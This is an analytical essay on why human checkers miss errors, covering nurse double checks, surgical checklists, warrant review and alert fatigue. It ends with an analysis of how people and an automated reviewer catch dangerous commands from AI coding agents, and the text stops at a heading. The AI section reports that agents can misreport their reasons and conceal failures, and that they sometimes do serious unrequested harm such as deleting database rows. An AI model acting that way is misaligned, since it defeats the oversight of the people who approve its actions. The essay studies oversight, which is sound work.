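A year later, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and judged the evidence insufficient. Only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed, and none measured harm to patients. They rated three studies as good. By their reading, one of these showed a benefit, one showed no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule.

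PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* objects that both of the good studies that measured effectiveness favoured double checks. These were the trial by Douglass and colleagues and an observational study that linked double checks to lower odds of error. The disagreement is probably about how much weight to give the trial's uncertain result for the wrong dose. It is easier to agree that the trial found a large benefit for an obvious error and that two thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the subtle one.

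Neither the review nor that trial settled whether checking independently helps, so Westbrook's team tested it in a randomised simulation trial, published in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour sessions. In each session, two nurses prepared some sets of drugs with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The researchers planted errors in the drugs, giving the nurses 640 chances to detect one.

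| | Single check | Independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

A second nurse's check adds less than it would if the two nurses' misses were independent. A single nurse misses 33.7% of errors. If a second nurse were equally good at finding the errors the first missed, both would miss only about 11%, and the pair would catch 89%. The actual pairs caught 77.7%, which implies that the second check caught roughly 34% of the errors the first missed, about half the rate of a nurse working alone. This is probably because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

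Nurses also seemed to put in less effort when they knew a colleague would check after them. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. That figure must refer to individual nurses, because pairs as a whole found more errors than single checkers did.

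In the simulation, double checks helped experienced nurses, but these nurses caught fewer errors alone than their junior colleagues, so a second check had more to add. Nurses with under two years' experience gained nothing from a second check. This is hard to reconcile with the Sydney ward, where nurses at that stage were the most likely to ask for an optional check. Perhaps asking for help with a dose that looks odd is more useful than having a colleague check every dose, or perhaps the lower error rate on the ward had another cause.

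Westbrook concludes that hospitals should end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. She cites a US children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and nearly 38,000 doses, neither reported errors nor deaths changed significantly. Reported errors are weak evidence, since removing the second checker also removes someone who could notice and report a mistake. The death figures are more reassuring, but drug errors cause few deaths, so a modest increase in those deaths could go unnoticed.

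ECRI would keep independent double checks for selected high-risk drugs. Patient Safety Solutions similarly objects to Westbrook's ward study, arguing that checks become perfunctory when a hospital requires them for most doses. Both positions allow for fewer checks than the Sydney hospital required. But the nurses in the trial overwhelmingly thought that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward, so a hospital that keeps them for a few drugs must still make time for them. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues (2025) describe a UK programme that plans to reduce double checks in some places and compare the results with those from other places, which would provide better evidence than either side has now.

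### What the checker is told to look for

The wording of a check can matter more than the number of people who make it. At a Canadian hospital, researchers saw that chemotherapy nurses using a checklist for infusion pumps often skipped checking the patient's identity, which the form mentioned only in the instructions at the top. The researchers wrote a new checklist with a specific step for comparing the name and record number on the patient's armband with the drug label. Ten nurses then tried both checklists in a simulated clinic with planted errors.

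| Planted error | Caught with old list | Caught with new list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 15% | 80% |
| Pump set incorrectly | 90% | 80% |
| Drug label doesn't match the order | 45% | 60% |
| Order is clinically inappropriate | 0% | 0% |

The new item raised detection of the wrong patient by 65 percentage points. The researchers had also added a stop sign and a question asking whether the order made sense. This second change had no effect, and nurses missed every clinically inappropriate order with either list. A third change had the nurse read the pump before the prescription, to make the check more independent, but it didn't improve detection of incorrect pump settings. The nurses still had to compare the numbers they had copied with the order, and may then have seen what they expected to see.

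Pfeiffer (2020) draws on this experiment to distinguish two activities that hospitals both call double-checking. Comparing a label with a prescription takes attention, while noticing that the prescription is wrong for a child of this weight takes clinical thought. A person absorbed in the first task may not switch to the second. Hospitals could have someone else, such as a pharmacist, do the second task before the drug reaches the ward.

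People also skip many of the steps in a check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff handled an opioid in a room with planted errors and completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. The most common item was the dose, which 48% checked. Nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates, and doctors were better at spotting a documented allergy, so a mixed pair might catch more errors than a pair from the same profession.

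More complete checks would solve only part of the problem. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that were present when nurses began their double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the error. In the other 15, they apparently didn't check that step. If those 29 were all the errors present when the checks began, the catch rate was probably below about 10%, by the rule of three. If the 29 include only errors that reached the patient, the catch rate could be higher.

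Hospitals often respond to poor checking with reminders, training and software that requires a second signature. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found reports that such measures lead nurses to complete more checks. But researchers often count a check as complete if it was recorded, whether the nurse recalculated the dose or glanced at the syringe. A hospital could therefore raise its completion rate from 70% to 100% without catching more errors.

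### Surgical checklists

Surgery has the best-known dispute over whether a completed checklist means that people did the checks. Surgical teams go through the World Health Organization's 19-item safety checklist aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. In 2009, an international team reported results from eight hospitals that had introduced it, in cities as different as Seattle and Manila. Five years later, researchers in Ontario compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. The province had required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.

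| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: patients | 3,733 | 3,955 |
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: operations | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death, which would save many lives, but not with the near halving that the first study found.

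Supporters of the checklist replied that the Ontario hospitals may not really have used it. The hospitals reported using it in almost every operation, but this was self-reported, and three months is a short time to change how a surgical team works. Such reports can be inaccurate. At a US children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance, observers watched 142 operations and saw the teams carry out an average of four of the 13 items.

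The first study had no comparison group, and the staff knew that researchers were watching. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, which resemble Ontario's more closely, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could be due to chance. But the researchers also found that the share of patients who received all six of a set of basic safety measures, such as antibiotics at the right time, rose from 34% to 57%. That makes it more plausible that the checklist caused at least some of the improvement.

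The first study shows what can happen when a hospital introduces the checklist with outside support and close attention, while the Ontario study shows what happened when a whole province adopted it under pressure to report high compliance. A manager considering a company-wide sign-off should expect results closer to Ontario's, unless someone also checks that people do what they sign for.

### Judges and electronic warrants

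Observers are expensive, but software can record how long a reviewer had a document open. Utah's electronic search warrant system records this to the second. A police officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of why a search is justified, and the on-call judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020.

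Judges approved 93% of the applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review took 3:03 minutes (2:50 for approvals and 6:54 for denials), and about one in nine took a minute or less. The system probably didn't cause this pace, since researchers who sat in on 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study found a median of 2:12.

The median affidavit for an approved warrant had 979 words, which take a little over four minutes to read at the average adult speed of 238 words per minute. But about half the text is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and other matter a judge could reasonably skim. The median affidavit had 465 words of facts, which take about two minutes to read. A judge who spent 2 minutes 50 seconds on a typical warrant could have read the facts, but would have had little time left to think about them.

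De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the approved warrants. One of their main reasons is that an affidavit's length barely correlated with the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), de Figueiredo interprets this as a sign of "perfunctory reading".

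That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The clock keeps running if a judge opens an affidavit and then takes a phone call or goes to bed, and the analysis included reviews of up to 43 hours. A few such cases can hide a relationship that holds for ordinary reviews. The medians for different types of crime, which long interruptions barely affect, show a much more regular pattern:

| Suspected crime | Median length (words) | Median time to approve | Words per minute |
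|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Drugs | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice or morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

Judges took longer over the types of warrant that had longer affidavits, at a fairly steady 335 to 411 words per minute. (These speeds are approximate because they divide one median by another.) That is fast, but the judges don't seem to have ignored the affidavits. Individual reviews varied far more, and some judges took nine or ten times as long as colleagues in the same district.

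The fastest reviews are harder to defend. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, De Figueiredo and colleagues found 1,863 warrants that a judge approved within a minute. Their affidavits were about as long as the others. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search based on nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts. Reading them all in that time would have required about 3,500 words per minute, some 15 times the average speed. Near-duplicate affidavits were no more common among these warrants than among the rest, though they may innocently explain some quick approvals, since a judge who receives several from one investigation needs to read only one closely.

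### What time per decision can prove

The recorded time is the most a judge can have spent reading, so a very short time can prove that nobody read the whole document, though a long one doesn't prove that anybody did. Denials took longer, perhaps because judges looked more closely at doubtful applications, but judges also had to write down a reason for refusing.

Proof that a judge didn't read the whole affidavit doesn't show that the judge made an error, because the application may have been sound. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2019), Utah's courts defended their judges by pointing out that there was no evidence of anyone's rights being violated. That lack of evidence means little unless someone has looked for bad warrants.

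De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found that most were justified, but that several had weak or overly broad grounds. Among 40 of the warrants approved within a minute, they found one that authorised the police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector, without naming its owner. A judge had signed it after 39 seconds. The mistake was probably harmless, but a careful reader would have caught it.

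These examples show that judges miss errors, but not what share they miss. Calculating a catch rate would also require the applications that judges refused, which the state deletes within months. The researchers also didn't report whether bad warrants were more common among quick approvals than among slow ones. This could be tested in Utah because judges there take turns on call, so fast and slow judges in the same district should receive similar applications over time. If searches approved by the fast judges turned up evidence less often, or if defence lawyers more often showed that the grounds for them were inadequate, that would suggest that slower review catches more errors.

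People who spend longer on a check don't always catch more errors. In the chemotherapy simulation, nurses caught more errors with the new list than with the old one, even though they spent less time per pump (an average of 1 minute 55 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 16 seconds). With either list, they caught most incorrect pump settings in about two minutes, but none of the inappropriate orders. Similarly, a judge who knows which paragraph usually contains the weak point may do better in two minutes than a colleague who reads every word in five.

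### Denials signed in bulk

Some checkpoints allow too little time for any such skill. In 2023, the US investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on internal documents from the health insurer Cigna. A program flagged claims whose diagnosis wasn't one Cigna accepted for the treatment, and a company doctor signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing 50 at a time took ten seconds.

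Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added nothing to the program's decisions on individual patients. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine claims and denied nobody care because it took place after treatment. The denials may still have been right, since a doctor who studied each file would have changed few of the results if the program applied a sound rule correctly. But somebody would have to test the program to find out, because a patient can't judge its accuracy from the doctor's name on the letter.

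Successful appeals can reveal some wrong denials, but Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal when it added one test to the program. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who pay the bill, so the share of appeals that succeed would overstate the error rate. Counting successful appeals would miss most of the errors. Independent doctors could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of a few hundred denials against the full medical files.

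## Why do people miss errors in checks they repeat?

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes nurses on three children's wards in the north of England who, like the Sydney nurses, signed for primed checks. A researcher spent 230 hours watching staff handle medicines there. The rules required two nurses to verify most medicines independently, but the nurses completed very few independent checks. Usually the first nurse showed the bottle and named the drug and the amount, and "the other person just says, yes or no".

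The nurses were short of time and colleagues, and some also saw little point in rechecking a familiar drug. One had given a child the same dose for three shifts and said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

This is sensible for any single dose. Suppose a familiar dose has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being wrong, and a nurse gives 3,000 such doses a year. The nurse has a 55% chance of meeting no error all year, which would make the checks seem useless. But 1,000 such nurses would together meet about 600 wrong doses a year. Finding them all would take about 530 hours of checking per error, at the 6.4 minutes per check that Westbrook's team measured. Whether that time is worth spending depends on how much harm the errors would do, which the nurse at the bedside can't see.

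The nurse's argument also has two gaps. Even if the prescription has not changed since Wednesday, someone prepares a new syringe today and can draw up the wrong amount. The child's condition may also have changed, so that a drug that was suitable on Wednesday no longer is. A doctor on one of the wards recalled a patient who had reacted badly to a medicine for three days before a pharmacist arrived on the Monday and identified the cause.

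Lack of time explains some missed errors. Experiments and field studies point to four other causes: errors are rare, the requests look alike, someone else is also checking, and the reviewer can't see what matters.

### When errors are rare

Psychologists study how a target's rarity affects whether people find it using visual search tasks, in which people judge whether an image contains a target, such as a gun in an X-ray. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

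Trained professionals also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, under invented names, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours.

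| Search task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe's first experiment | 7% (in 50% of images) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Radiologists reading mammograms | 12% (in 50%) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Players of an airport-security game | 8% (items appearing over 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing under 0.15% of the time) |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in their daily work. In the later session, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the images contained enough information. The comparison isn't perfect, since the radiologists knew that the later session was a study. But people would presumably try harder when they believe the patient is real, so lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation.

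The game results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* suggest that the chance of missing a target depends on how often that kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. A reviewer who often catches typing errors may still be bad at spotting a rare security hole. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may partly explain why they missed them more often.

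One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they object to something rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift toward demanding stronger evidence, about 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift is probably smaller, because the biggest shifts came from small studies. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably.

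If a higher threshold were the only change, the radiologists' false alarm rate should have dropped from 27% to about 10% under the standard model of such decisions, but it fell only to 20%. Chance could explain much of the gap, because there were only 50 healthy cases. Inattention could also explain it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that participants missed rare targets mainly because their minds had drifted.

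A higher threshold for rare events is often reasonable. Let b be the base rate, k the cost of a false alarm and L the loss if a harmful item gets through. To keep losses low, a reviewer should reject an item if its appearance is more typical of harmful items than of sound ones by a factor of more than

(1 − b)/b × k/L.

If 0.1% of items are harmful and a missed harmful item costs the same as a false alarm, a reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely for a harmful item as for a harmless one. The reviewer should therefore almost never object. For the engineer who approves commands on the customer database, a false alarm costs $20 and a harmful command $20,000. Ignoring later safeguards, this lowers the factor from 999 to about 1, so the engineer should reject any command that looks even slightly more like the harmful ones than the harmless ones. The engineer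 learns from daily work how rare harm is, but learns little about how large the loss would be.

Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every item whether they were right, probably because they were nearly always told that they had correctly found nothing. Approving an agent's commands may have a similar effect, since the work usually continues without visible trouble after each approval. An approval can feel correct at the time even if the damage appears a week later.

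### Which remedies work against rarity

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the many remedies that have failed to remove this effect, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but it returned when they then had to decide whether that item was a target, as any real reviewer must.

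*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only one raised detection. In that one, people saw bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, during the ordinary task. False alarms also rose. The group also tested newly trained airport screeners. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were better at finding banned objects in a set that contained many of them, and that the improvement lasted when the objects became rare again.

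Becker and colleagues instead scattered the extra targets through the task, much as airports do with projected threats. In one experiment, 81 students looked for the letters T and O, which each appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers added 50 seeded displays to 150 ordinary ones, and one of the two letters was the target in 80% of the seeded displays. Students then found that letter in 79% of the ordinary displays that contained it, up from 71%. The rise for the other letter, from 67% to 70%, could have been due to chance.

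In an earlier experiment, seeding did not help people find a letter that never appeared in the seeds. Eye tracking suggested that this was because seeding drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the seeded letter. If a company seeds only commands that delete files, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting deletions but not at spotting a command that sends customer data to a stranger.

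Feedback on the seeds wasn't essential, but students who received it did better overall. This is compatible with the pooled result, because feedback on a seed shows that a target was there, while feedback on ordinary items mostly confirms that there was none.

The laboratory evidence for seeding is fairly good, provided that the seeds resemble real errors, but the workplace evidence is thinner. Seeds made up a quarter of the displays in the letter experiment, which is more than most offices would tolerate, compared with 2.9% of bags at the European airport. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Double screening is a demanding standard, though, and seeding could still help a person who works alone.

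### When every request looks the same

People respond less and less to something they encounter repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. This can happen even when errors are common, as long as the requests look alike. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which attention to a message dropped from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures.

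Much of that drop is harmless, since nobody needs to read the same text three times. It becomes dangerous when the content changes but still looks familiar. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, summarises an experiment in which people saw a rapid series of dialog boxes, and only 14% noticed immediately when the text changed. Permission prompts have the same weakness, because the box looks the same whether the command inside it runs tests or deletes a table.

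Vance and colleagues followed the process for longer, showing people security warnings in a brain scanner over five working days and tracking their eye movements. Attention partly recovered overnight but fell over the week, though it fell less for warnings that varied in appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling. In a second experiment, people installed apps on mobile devices over three weeks and heeded fewer and fewer privacy warnings, but the decline was smaller among those who saw varying warnings. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the university's summary, reports that small changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

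This is decent evidence that varying warnings slows habituation for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence that variety helps people catch errors, because someone who heeded every warning would score perfectly without judging any of them. A red background on a random tenth of prompts may make people look again, but it doesn't help them work out which command is dangerous.

Doctors get a similar stream of warnings when they prescribe. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of the 7,098 drug interaction alerts its software issued. At two academic medical centres described in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

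These figures, like approval rates, don't show how many of the decisions were mistakes, but some overrides harm patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* cites a study of overridden interaction alerts that counted 22 serious adverse drug events in three months.

The number of alerts may matter more than how long a clinician has been seeing them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, clinicians' acceptance of reminders about good practice fell by about 30% with each additional reminder per patient visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and the data did not show that clinicians gradually stop responding to a new alert. They may have learned that repeated reminders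 contain no new information.

These results suggest that it is better to remove requests that always get the same answer than to redesign how they look. The review of overridden alerts similarly recommends raising the threshold for an alert and regularly revising the most frequent ones. But the link between fewer alerts and better attention is only a correlation. Clinicians with complicated patients receive more alerts, and more of those alerts may not apply. A hospital could test whether fewer alerts improve attention by removing the least useful ones for randomly chosen doctors and comparing how many important alerts they and the other doctors miss.

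### When someone else is also checking

People often put in less effort when they share responsibility for a result, which psychologists call social loafing. Zhao and colleagues note that two nurses may each rely on the other, and that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior's work. In Westbrook's simulation, early-career nurses caught more errors alone than as the first of two checkers.

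Adding a second checker can bring no benefit if each person relies on the other and checks less carefully. Suppose a careful nurse catches 70% of errors alone. Two such nurses who miss errors independently would catch 91%. If each relaxes and catches only 45%, together they catch about 70%, the same as one careful nurse.

Passing a doubtful case to someone more senior can also leave nobody responsible for it. On the English wards, guidelines required staff to refer unclear orders to the prescriber. Doctors there told Sutherland that the note "Doctor Informed" often just meant the problem had been passed to someone who knew equally little. The doctor who took the call would ask the nurse what they wanted done, and the record then showed that two professionals had been involved in a decision neither had really made.

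When people check a machine's work, the corresponding problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. This may explain why the developers who started from ChatGPT's list of comments found so few of the problems it had missed, though they may also have used up some of their time and patience on the list.

Trusting a good system is often rational. If an AI system is right 98% of the time, a person who always agrees with it is also right 98% of the time, which is more often than many people would be on their own. But that person catches none of the system's errors. A better system also makes errors rarer, and people miss more errors when they are rare, in addition to those they miss because they trust the system.

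The usual remedy is to hide the first checker's result until the second has decided. This should reduce anchoring, the pull of an answer someone has already seen. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring in people who work with AI, and the ChatGPT experiment indirectly supports the remedy. How a machine presents its result also matters. *The message matters* reports that changing a detection program's recommendation affects how well people find rare cancers.

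Hiding the first checker's result from the second can't cure social loafing, because the second checker still knows that a colleague is checking too. The early-career nurses relaxed even though their checks were independent. Recording each checker's answer separately, and seeding errors to see who catches them, would make individual effort visible. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which filming people during a search improved their overall detection, though rare targets remained harder to find. One experiment found that having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect, but another found that it didn't.

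### When the error is not on the screen

Even an attentive reviewer who works alone will miss an error that doesn't show in the available information, for example when a clinician renewing a prescription sees only dispensing records.

Repeating a check is more likely to catch errors missed through inattention than errors that are hard to detect. *Errors in visual search* concludes that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a good chance of finding them. When targets were hard to see, people tended to miss the same ones again. Repeating a check helps least when the reviewer has no access to the fact that would reveal the error.

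This suggests that a company can diagnose a failing checkpoint by mixing the errors that got through with sound items and showing them to several fresh reviewers who have plenty of time. If most of the reviewers find an error, the original reviewer had the information needed to catch it but missed it through inattention, haste or too high a threshold. If none of them find it, reminding people to concentrate won't help, and the company needs to change what the screen shows or who does the review. The cancers in the mammography experiment clearly belong to the first group, but the researchers had deliberately chosen visible ones.

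People who check an AI agent's work commonly lack information they need, because they often read the agent's own description of that work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite evidence that agents can misreport the reasons for their actions and conceal failures. An approver who reads only the agent's summary is relying on the agent to report the mistakes that the approval should catch.

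The obvious remedy is to show reviewers the consequences of what they approve. A prompt to approve a folder cleanup could list the 340 files the command would delete and mark those without a backup. The evidence for this is indirect. In the PINCER trial, pharmacists who worked from searches of patients' full records reduced hazards that ordinary prescription renewals had left in place. The pharmacist who recognised the drug reaction on the English ward brought different expertise as well as a fresh look. A direct test would plant harmful commands and randomly assign reviewers to see them with or without their predicted effects.

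More information can also hide the important part, since agents already produce more text than people can read. A specific question can direct attention to one fact. On the chemotherapy checklist, the step for comparing the armband with the drug label helped nurses far more than the general question about whether the order made sense. "Which of these files has no backup?" is therefore probably a better question than "Are you sure?", because nobody can answer it without looking. But a specific question only helps with the error its author had in mind.

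### Why training and reminders seldom suffice

Expertise does little to stop people missing rare errors. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals in how far rarity shifted their thresholds, and the radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers had between five and 30 years' experience.

Reminders also fail when working conditions keep people from following them. At one of the hospitals Sutherland and colleagues studied, managers encouraged nurses to wear red aprons while preparing drugs, to show that they should not be interrupted. When the researcher visited, the aprons were usually in boxes propping up a laptop. The same hospital repeatedly urged nurses to scan barcodes before giving medicines. But spilled liquid made labels unreadable and other staff took the computers, so one nurse overrode the scanner to avoid delaying a child's treatment.

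Effort does help. According to its title, the 2025 paper on intrinsic motivation found that motivation reduces the low-prevalence effect, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found the same for rewards. But reviewers have to sustain that effort through months of checks that almost never find anything, and they can't simply decide to stop their minds from wandering. Telling people they missed targets that weren't there also reduces the effect, but an employer who did this would be deceiving the reviewers and would probably get more false alarms.

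Zhao and colleagues found only four studies of ways to improve nurses' adherence to double checks, and the evaluations were limited and inconsistent. They recommend requiring independent checks in higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff, space and equipment to do them. Dropping the other checks can be difficult even when the law doesn't require them. A nurse responsible for medication safety told Sutherland and colleagues that no law required two nurses to check oral medicines. The hospital's children's service immediately refused an offer to remove the rule.

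## How many errors do people catch when they approve the actions of AI agents?

People miss errors in permission prompts because harmful commands are rare, the requests look alike, and it is hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how many dangerous commands 1,053 paid testers stopped under these conditions.

A research vendor recruited professionals as testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The company also tested the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

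| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the errors, and the automated reviewer caught 89%. Because there were many testers, the margin of error on their rate is only about two percentage points.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. If the testers refused ordinary prompts about as often as Claude Code users do (3%), someone who clicked "no" at random at that rate would have stopped about 3% of the dangerous commands. By that comparison, people were clearly responding to the content of the prompts early in a session but did little better than chance after 50 prompts.

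Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same people as they got tired. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Habituation is a likely cause of the drop but may not explain all of it.

### What people add to the automated reviewer

People stopped six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, an added catch rate of 5.2%. Together, people and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. Adding the reviewer to human approval helps far more, since the reviewer stopped 800 of the 910 commands that people approved (88%).

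The 5.2% estimate is based on only six catches, so the true added catch rate could be between about 2% and 11%. The range may be wider, because the published results omit how many different commands the experiment used. If a few commands account for most of the 116 misses, the 5.2% mainly reflects how people respond to those commands.

People stopped 5.2% of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, compared with 14.6% of the commands it stopped. If they had done equally well on both groups, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people too.

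In the example of the engineer who approves commands on a customer database, 0.1% of commands are harmful, each costs $20,000 if nothing stops it, later safeguards would prevent a fifth of the harm anyway, and a review costs $2.40 including false alarms. If the engineer caught 13.6% of harmful commands, a review would prevent about $2.18 in losses on average, slightly less than it costs. If an automated reviewer screened the commands first and performed as it did in the experiment, a human review would prevent only about nine cents in losses. It would then pay for itself only if a harmful command cost more than about $530,000.

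### How closely the test matches real work

Anthropic sells the product, ran the comparison and used it to justify changing the product's default settings. It published the counts, so others can check the arithmetic. The counts don't show how many sound commands either side stopped in the experiment, but in an earlier test on its employees' ordinary work, Anthropic found that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of actions.

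The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer with a week of unsaved work might read more carefully. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often harder to spot.

Because each tester saw only one seeded command, the results also can't show how catches are spread among people. Everyone might stop about one dangerous command in seven, or a seventh of people might stop nearly every one they see. In the second case, a company could gain a lot by identifying the careful reviewers and sending them the riskiest requests.

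People in the experiment judged the commands without knowing which ones the reviewer had let through. If a person instead checked only the commands that the reviewer had passed, dangerous commands would be about nine times rarer than in the experiment, and the person might trust the reviewer to have caught the dangerous ones. Both differences would probably lower the added catch rate to below 5.2%.

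But real users know better than the testers did what they meant when they gave the agent its task. In most of the reviewer's earlier misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the code. The person who wrote the instruction is well placed to catch such a mistake. The testers had an assigned task and no project of their own, so the experiment may understate how many errors real users catch.

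### Anthropic's usage data

In their own work, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans. Anthropic has also published a comparison that counts harm instead of approvals.

The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

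These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so we can't compare the two modes without knowing what share of sessions the safety systems flagged in each. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions. If the systems flagged 3,000 automated sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 72, slightly more than in manual mode. If they flagged only 500, it would have occurred in 12, about a fifth as many as in manual mode. The share flagged could easily differ between modes, for example if the systems also flag dangerous attempts that the reviewer blocked.

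Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live payment system may keep manual approval because mistakes there are expensive, and those sessions would contain more serious harm however they were reviewed.

People didn't see every command in manual mode, either. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python. Auto mode ignores rules that broad. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison is still relevant to a company choosing between the two modes as people actually use them, but it is weak evidence of how well people judge the prompts they see.

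### When nobody sees the prompt

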